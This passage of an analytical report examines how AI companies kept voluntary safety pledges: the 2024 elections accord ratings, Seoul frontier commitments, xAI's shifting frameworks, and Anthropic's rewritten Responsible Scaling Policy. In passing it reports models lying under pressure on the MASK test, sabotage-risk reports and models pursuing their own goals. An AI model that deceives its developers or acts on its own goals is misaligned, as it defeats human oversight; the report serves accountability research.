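- **Not applicable:** it could not reasonably have fulfilled the promise with the products it sells, or had told the reviewers so.

The raters were stricter where the accord used firm wording than where it only offered examples. They then based each company's composite score on its best rating for each promise across the three reports.

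The Brennan Center (2025) published the ratings company by company. Adding up the composite scores for all 27 signatories gives:

| Promise | Met | Partly met | Not met or no information | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Assess models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Detect content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Address content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Share across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
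| Be open with the public | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Engage with civil society | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Raise public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 59 | 62 | 20 |

Companies gave full evidence for 38% of the promises that applied to them and partial evidence for 30%. Only Google and OpenAI gave full evidence for all eight promises. NetApp and Zefr, an advertising technology company, reported nothing, although Zefr had less opportunity to report because Warner's office never wrote to it.

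Thirteen companies gave no evidence on public awareness, the most for any commitment. Assessing models had the highest share of companies giving no evidence, 11 of the 21 to which it applied. Openness had the smallest share of full marks, 6 out of 23. Warner's questions partly explain these results, because none dealt directly with testing models or publishing policies. He did ask about public education, so companies that skipped it in their replies have less of an excuse.

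### What the ratings can bear

According to the appendix, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report and the other 34.5% to companies whose report did not cover the promise. Like a zero in the White House study, the rating therefore does not show that a company broke its promise.

The reviewers also applied the standard unevenly. Amazon's composite rating for assessing its models is "met" because of its emailed reply, which the Brennan Center (2025) released. The email describes testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and does not mention elections. Meta's rating for the same promise is only "partly met", and the recorded reason is that Meta gave no examples of testing for deceptive election content. Pages that Amazon linked to may explain some of the difference, but on the email alone Amazon's rating looks too generous.

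Two details in the main review need care when cited. It says that fewer than half of the companies provided a progress report for the accord's website, but the 14 accounts there cover just over half of the 27 companies. The reviewers may have counted LinkedIn and GitHub with their owner, Microsoft, which would give 12. The review also says Google contributed €25 million to the Global Fact Check Fund, but the appendix lists the €25 million as funding for media literacy programmes and Google's support for the fund separately. The review's figure that 85% of companies gave Warner some information matches 22 of the 26 he wrote to, if LinkedIn and GitHub count as having answered through Microsoft.

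The Brennan Center made four recommendations for future accords:

- Set out in detail what companies must report and how outsiders can verify it.
- Have signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, under a board of experts from academia and civil society.
- Involve nonprofits and researchers in drafting the accord and in regular evaluations afterwards.
- Have journalists, academics and the public monitor the companies, to raise the reputational cost of breaking a promise.

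The audit fund would have made the most difference. More detailed reporting rules would have supplied some of the missing information, but reviewers would still have had to rely on the companies' own accounts. The Brennan Center also argued that no voluntary accord can replace enforceable regulation.

### After the promise expired

The eight steps ran to the end of 2024, and the accord did not assign anyone to keep a record after that. In June 2025 the progress page still had no later round of reports. The Munich Security Conference organised the accord. Its page, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, says that the conference coordinates and supports the signatories, but the latest activity listed there is a roundtable in February 2025. In September 2025 the conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* still offered a contact for companies wishing to sign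 and still listed TrueMedia, a deepfake-detection nonprofit that had shut down that January.

Warner returned to the subject before the 2026 midterm elections, in letters dated 16 March 2026. Warner (2026) called voluntary efforts such as the accord "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but also some of the only meaningful interventions available. He listed measures that he encouraged companies to adopt and invited them to commit to these publicly. He asked no questions, even about what companies had done under the accord, and set no deadline, which made the letters much less useful for a tracker than those of 2024.

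The recipients had changed too. According to MeriTalk's *Warner Urges Tech Firms to Crack Down on Election Deepfakes* (2026), Warner wrote to 17 companies. Eight of them, including Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, were not signatories, and 18 of the 27 signatories, including Amazon, got no letter of their own. This was a reasonable choice for addressing deepfakes in 2026, since Midjourney makes images, while NetApp, a signatory, sells data storage. But it meant nobody asked most of the signatories whether they had kept their measures in place.

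By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the only major companies that had published plans addressing generative AI in that year's elections (Bernard, 2026, *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*). OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to "the foundation we laid in 2024" without naming the accord. Many of the measures it describes would have counted under the accord, including Content Credentials, watermarks on images and a public tool for checking whether OpenAI's products had made an image. OpenAI has gone beyond what it reported in 2024, but under its own policy, which it can revise alone.

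By October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated political ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). Campaigns rather than AI companies ran the ads, and not all of them were deceptive. But many did not disclose the use of AI, and one that showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards reading "Death to America" came close to what the accord defined as deceptive.

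Myers reported in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* that OpenAI and Anthropic set up election "war rooms" that autumn to catch misuse of their chatbots. Meta and other social media platforms, by contrast, had cut back the teams that police election disinformation, under pressure from Republicans and later the Trump administration, who accused them of censoring conservative views. The accord did not cover cuts that a signatory made after 2024, so a tracker could not record them as a breach.

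## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the groups that graded them

Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, agreeing to publish their safety frameworks by the time the next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Of the major AI pledges up to then, this was the first to specify a document that outsiders could look for by a set date. The election accord had an end date but no deadline for companies to deliver anything.

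The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, xAI and Zhipu. Governments signed separate statements at the same summit.

### What the companies promised

The UK government's text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain most of the substance. In them, each company agreed to:

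1. assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models come to them
3. explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including how it will secure unreleased model weights
4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold

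The fourth paragraph also contains the strongest promise in the document, where companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Elsewhere, they agreed to assign staff and resources to these commitments, to be open with the public about them, and to explain how outsiders are involved. They also reaffirmed most of the commitments the White House had collected in 2023.

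Each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It should take input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, but only "as appropriate". The promise not to develop or deploy a model therefore depends on the company's own thresholds, and a vague threshold may never trigger it. Companies do have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which reduces this risk somewhat.

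The deadline applied only to publishing the framework. On 10 February 2025 anyone could check whether a company had published one and what was in it, but they could test the promise to stop only once a model reached a threshold.

The commitments also let companies change their approach as the science develops, but they must publish their reasons. The text defines frontier models as those that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company that trails the leaders could argue that it has no frontier models and therefore nothing to publish. Samsung could argue this fairly plausibly, since the only framework METR found from it concerns on-device AI.

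Early reactions were favourable, with reservations. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. The article also noted that four developers had agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough given this record, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

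The new commitment required much more work from some companies than from others. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, so it had already met the publication requirement when it signed.

Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The text set the same deadline for all signatories which, read literally, gave the newcomers three days to meet it.

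### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project, the watchdog that also logs changes to company policies, released its Seoul Commitment Tracker at the deadline. The tracker covers the 16 original signatories and divides their commitments into five components. The Midas Project (2025) announced the results on 19 February. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled all five components.

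The announcement credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. But it described the risk thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

"Ten of 16 fell short" is a strict count, because a company that missed one component counts the same as one that published nothing. The letter grades make finer distinctions but depend more on judgement. They mainly covered the quality of the policies as written, and reflected companies' actions only where there was evidence of them. At the launch, the group's founder told readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take". The announcement nine days later left out this caution.

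Graders could not assess the frameworks that Meta and Google published shortly before the deadline without using some judgment of their own. Meta limited certain security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google stated that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google's condition is not unreasonable in itself, and AI Lab Watch has recommended similar conditions, but the text Google agreed to in Seoul did not include it. That text also doesn't specify whether a framework with such a clause fulfils the promise, so graders have to decide.

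### How a UN agency cited the tracker

The tracker reached a wider audience through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites it as finding that only six firms had fully met the commitments, while four had partly complied and six had fallen short. These numbers agree with The Midas Project's own, since the last two groups add up to ten.

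The ITU's wording is less faithful. "Fully met the commitments" suggests that six companies had done everything they promised, but the tracker's best grade was a B- and its makers thought every company's thresholds were vague. The ITU also left out the letter grades and the founder's caution, and its footnote gives the tracker's title but no author, date or address. The founder intended to update the grades as companies revised their policies, so a reader who looks up the tracker later may find different results and be unable to tell which version the ITU used.

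The citation in the UN report may well bring the campaign group's judgement to officials who would never have looked at the group's website, but it does not add a second judgement. The press coverage of xAI's missed deadline, discussed below, has the same limitation. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, both credited The Midas Project, so the two articles count as one observation.

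### METR's inventory

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, takes a different approach. For METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its staff went through the published frameworks, recorded which of nine elements each contained, and quoted the relevant passages. They gave no grades. The December 2025 version covers twelve frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
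|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
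| Accountability | 12 | |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | |

In the Seoul text, companies promise to set thresholds and not to develop or deploy models beyond them. Six frameworks contain thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Midas Project passed a different set of six companies, because it had named Meta among those falling short. METR's list shows no update to Meta's framework after its first publication, so the difference must come from the groups' tests. METR checked whether a halting condition existed, while The Midas Project also judged the quality of the policy.

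An inventory is easier to reproduce than a grade, but it doesn't distinguish weak clauses from strong ones, and it can go out of date. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that by July 2026 outside reviewers had concluded that four of those six companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. METR's table is safer to cite than its opening summary, which describes the policies in general as setting conditions for halting development and deployment. That description dates from August 2024 and was based on a smaller set of frameworks.

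*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) tried to measure quality more systematically by scoring twelve frameworks published after Seoul. It calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would still score only 54%, triple the median of about 18%. The paper also found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

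### Twelve out of how many?

METR's count of published frameworks looks like a simple fact, but the compliance rate depends on what one divides by. Twelve of 16 is 75%, and twelve of 20 is 60%. The first figure is wrong, because two of the twelve frameworks come from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16. The numerator has to cover the same companies as the denominator:

| What is counted | Number | Out of | Share |
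|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories with a framework, December 2025 | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Original signatories with a framework, December 2025 | 10 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Signatories whose framework has thresholds and both halting conditions, December 2025 | 6 | 20 | 30% |
| Original signatories that The Midas Project passed on every component, February 2025 | 6 | 16 | 37.5% |

Of the eight signatories outside METR's twelve, six had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had its on-device framework. Counting those two as compliant would raise the rate to 70%.

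The total had hardly changed since March 2025, when METR's earlier list had eleven frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia accounts for the whole increase since then. The summit deadline evidently led several companies to publish frameworks around the same time, and most of those that missed it did not publish one during the rest of the year.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives another count of 12, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026's finding that this many companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. The count covers only that year's activity, so it excludes any company that published in 2024 and changed nothing afterwards. It could also include companies that never signed in Seoul. It should therefore not be presented as a share of the 16 or 20 signatories.

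METR now arranges its index, *Published company policies*, by version. It lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, five of them from version 3.0 in February 2026 onwards. As of December 2026, the safest figure to cite is still twelve of 20, dated December 2025.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, gave Mistral a failing grade in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Mistral told Axios that the scorecard's approach penalises open models, which customers can run and adapt themselves, adding whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about who should apply safeguards after release, but it doesn't explain why Mistral, which agreed in Seoul to publish thresholds, had no framework on METR's list.

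### Google's missing report

Google published its framework on time, but its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune on 9 April 2025, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that Google had released the model without the usual safety report, which they described as an apparent violation of promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a report later. British parliamentarians then accused the company in a letter of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

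Both positions have some basis in the text. In Seoul, Google promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline for the report. If Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and published the report afterwards, it could say that it had kept to the wording. But when a report appears weeks after the public has started using a model, people have to decide whether to use it without the report, and outsiders can't tell in the meantime whether the assessment took place. A careful entry would record the dates of the release and the report, mark the commitment as met late, and note the lack of a deadline.

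Gallagher made a similar argument in a Midas Project newsletter in February 2026, after Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, on 12 February. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google's further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this to mean that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing and the jump in the score make that plausible but don't prove it. Even if it is true, Google may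 have done the tests its framework required, but outsiders had no way to check during that week.

### xAI's drafts, thresholds and new owner

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, has the most complicated record of any signatory. It published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, but according to Gallagher the draft consisted largely of placeholders. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it. Wiggers, reporting the missed date, placed the draft at the Seoul summit, which had taken place nine months earlier.

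In July, while the framework was still a draft, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The final framework followed in August, six months after the Seoul deadline and about three months after the one xAI had set for itself. Gallagher conflates the two deadlines in describing the framework as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline".

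The August framework was unusual in setting numerical thresholds. One was for MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on this test. The standard is lenient, but anyone with the score can check whether a model meets it, as the Seoul text requires. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time on MASK.

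xAI's defence was that the threshold didn't apply to a model for coding. A test of honest statements may indeed be a poor guide to the risks of a coding tool. But as a critic noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the framework made no exception for particular uses. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with software that acts for itself. The next relevant model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%. (Gallagher calls this its "honesty rate", but the comparison with the threshold makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty.)

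xAI revised the document in December 2025 to comply with a new Californian law. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) kept the MASK threshold, still with no exception for coding models, although the company had had four months to write one in. It also kept a second threshold, under which a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

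xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, drops both numbers. Under it, the company will proceed only if it determines, after weighing all the evidence, that the risks are "acceptable". This is closer to the Seoul promise in one respect, because it applies to developing a model as well as releasing it, and METR had found no condition for halting development in xAI's earlier policy. But outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit. Under the Seoul text, companies are meant to give reasons when they change their approach, and the new framework gives only a general one, that xAI may revise it as it gains experience.

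By then xAI also had a new owner, Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had announced the purchase in February 2026. The deal's structure protects SpaceX from any of xAI's legal liabilities, according to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026). In May, Musk announced that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). The new name was in use by July, when *xAI ceased independent operations, the company was renamed SpaceXAI* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) described the business as a division of SpaceX.

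It is therefore unclear who is now responsible for keeping the promise xAI made in Seoul. Inflection, which had signed the White House commitments, still existed after its founder left for Microsoft, but xAI may be disappearing into SpaceX, which never signed the Seoul commitments. The liability shield does not settle the question, because voluntary commitments create no legal liability, but it suggests that SpaceX did not mean to take on xAI's obligations by default.

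There is some evidence that the promise stayed with xAI, because commitments were still being made, at least in xAI's name, after Musk announced the end of the separate company. The June 2026 framework came out under the name xAI LLC nearly two months after his announcement, though it mentions neither Seoul nor SpaceX. In September, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* listed "xAI" among the companies that had signed the new White House accord.

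A tracker could reasonably keep the Seoul entry under xAI, record SpaceX as the owner from February 2026, and leave open whether SpaceX accepts the commitment. The UK government is best placed to settle this by asking SpaceX and amending the official list of signatories, which it last updated a year before the sale.

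## Company safety policies that were later rewritten

The Seoul text let companies revise their safety frameworks as long as they published their reasons. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best example of how this works in practice. It was the first such framework, and many other companies modelled theirs on it. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, one of which dropped the policy's best-known promise.

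### The promise to pause

Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and built it on if-then promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because safeguards for models several generations away were hard to specify.

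Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that the promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without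 equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many people seem to have read the promise as unconditional.

### Nine versions

The main changes, from Anthropic's own change logs and the comparison by Williams and Freund, are these:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of three, fewer fixed test methods, broader exception |
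| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI that does AI research instead of one, and a new threshold for weapons of mass destruction |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more promise to pause alone; roadmap, risk reports and some external review added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
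| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external review and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for AI research |

The newest version on record of Anthropic's policy is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is consistent with METR's count. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders, elects most of Anthropic's board.

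Some of the early edits mattered more than their descriptions suggest. When it released version 2.0, Anthropic reviewed its own first year and admitted four lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page:

- It finished a round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
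- In one area, it did not design its tests to leave the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It then loosened two of the rules it had failed to meet, doubling the interval between tests and replacing the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Its explanation, that the short interval had led to rushed testing, is reasonable. But a tracker has to judge conduct against the version in force at the time, because neither of these 2024 lapses would count as one under the current policy.

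Anthropic called the change in version 2.2 minor, but it narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before the company first activated ASL-3 safeguards that same month. Until then, the policy had explicitly exempted Anthropic only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users tricking a model than from theft of its weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may well be right.

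### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) splits the company's old promises into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will advocate but "cannot commit to following" alone. Protecting model weights against state-backed thieves, for instance, is now only a recommendation.

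In return, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and any internal model that poses significant extra risk. Each report must explain whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic promised external review of a report only if both the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. In February 2026, none of Anthropic's models was highly capable by this definition.

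The company did not rule out delays altogether. An appendix describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost.** It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

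This leaves out what is probably the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic has promised only to follow a procedure. If its argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors pose anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report, and the report must describe what the company did to encourage regulation.

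Another change in version 3.0 concerned AI that can do AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case showing how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the sabotage risks of Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, and the new Risk Reports cover similar topics.

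### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the world is a collective action problem, because it depends on what all developers do. If careful developers pause while others carry on, it argues, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

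In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests could not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to implement some of the higher safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had found that the strongest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

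Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy. Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. The old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a costly pause. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

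The argument about ambiguity has the best evidence, since the company had visibly struggled to say whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold. But it supports better thresholds, and doesn't explain why a company should be free to release a model it is sure is dangerous. Only the argument about competitors, which depends on a prediction, explains that.

### GovAI's assessment and the people who relied on the promise

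Williams and Freund, writing in a personal capacity, were at first "rather negative" about the new version but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind; kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate the extra risk from its models; or dropped the promise and explained why, which they prefer. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

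They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. A Risk Report that finds the risk too high but justifies the release anyway will not cause the same reaction. They were less worried than others because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

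According to Williams and Freund, critics mainly complain that Anthropic made the promise look more binding than it was. Anthropic's supporters can point to the footnote, but Anthropic used the word "commitment" in the opening sentence of version 2.2, and Williams and Freund say it failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. Some critics go further and say the promise really was stronger than the company now suggests.

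Anthropic's own account strengthens the complaint in one respect, because it shows that others acted on the promise, as the company had hoped. Anthropic lists among the policy's successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months and that the policy helped inform early AI laws. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul text, in which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do.

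The reply is that a promise the company would not have kept was unreliable, and that people are better off knowing this.

That reply is convincing for the future, but less so for anyone who defended the policy, copied it or based legislation on it between 2023 and 2026, when the exception was in a footnote.

### How Anthropic keeps its own record

Anthropic's policy page is one of the better company records. It lists each version with its date, keeps the old texts available, and includes a note on each change. For some versions, it also links to a redline that marks every edit.

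When Anthropic updated the page on 26 May 2026, it linked redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, where readers need them most. In version 3.0, the company promised to record the differences between versions in the policy's change log. In the entry for 3.0, it wrote only that this is a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the announcement, which doesn't contain the word "pause". Yet Williams and Freund note that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in a blog post that its biggest change was moving away from implied commitments to pause.

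Anthropic's notes on its policy changes can also be incomplete. The company states in the policy's change log that version 2.1 ended its commitment to define tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one, but the web page's summary of 2.1 mentions only the looser commitment that replaced it. Likewise, version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. Readers have to compare the two texts to find such changes.

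Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target date of goals that the company has met or changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would find ways round its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty. It recorded the goal as completed on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Outsiders can check the date and the wording, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

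### A threshold met and a voluntary delay

In an amended prospectus filed on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the AI research threshold in its rewritten policy, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this on the future models it expected, not on what current ones had done. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the company's rate of progress.

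Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy counts the threshold as met if the company observes *or expects* AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies the effective scale of models by 9 in a year, so double the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). The old policy required Anthropic to have specified safeguards in place or pause after crossing a threshold, subject to an exception. The new policy instead sets out a plan of security research, monitoring, alignment tests and Risk Reports with outside review.

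On 30 November Anthropic delayed its work, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on how to regulate AI, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). News reports describe the delay differently. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. UA.News (2026) reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Smaller research continued, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

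Anthropic's defenders can fairly cite this as evidence that the company will slow down without a promise. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause in the old policy, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. A tracker should log the delay as a new voluntary action to check in January 2027, not as compliance with the promise Anthropic withdrew.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

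OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, to say that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the overall risk of severe harm must not increase, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

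This is a smaller retreat than Anthropic's, because OpenAI kept its requirements as the default and allows adjustments only as exceptions. One condition is also easy to track, since the policy requires OpenAI to publicly acknowledge any adjustment. But OpenAI itself judges whether the other conditions hold, and its leadership can override its internal safety advisory group.

### OpenAI's computing promise

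In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

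Outsiders could not check the promise, though it looked unusually precise, because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, the total on which the 20% was based. The team closed before the four years were up, and the company could in principle have spent the rest of the computing power on similar work elsewhere. A tracker could record the closure as a fact and the shortfall as a press report.

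### Google's weapons pledge

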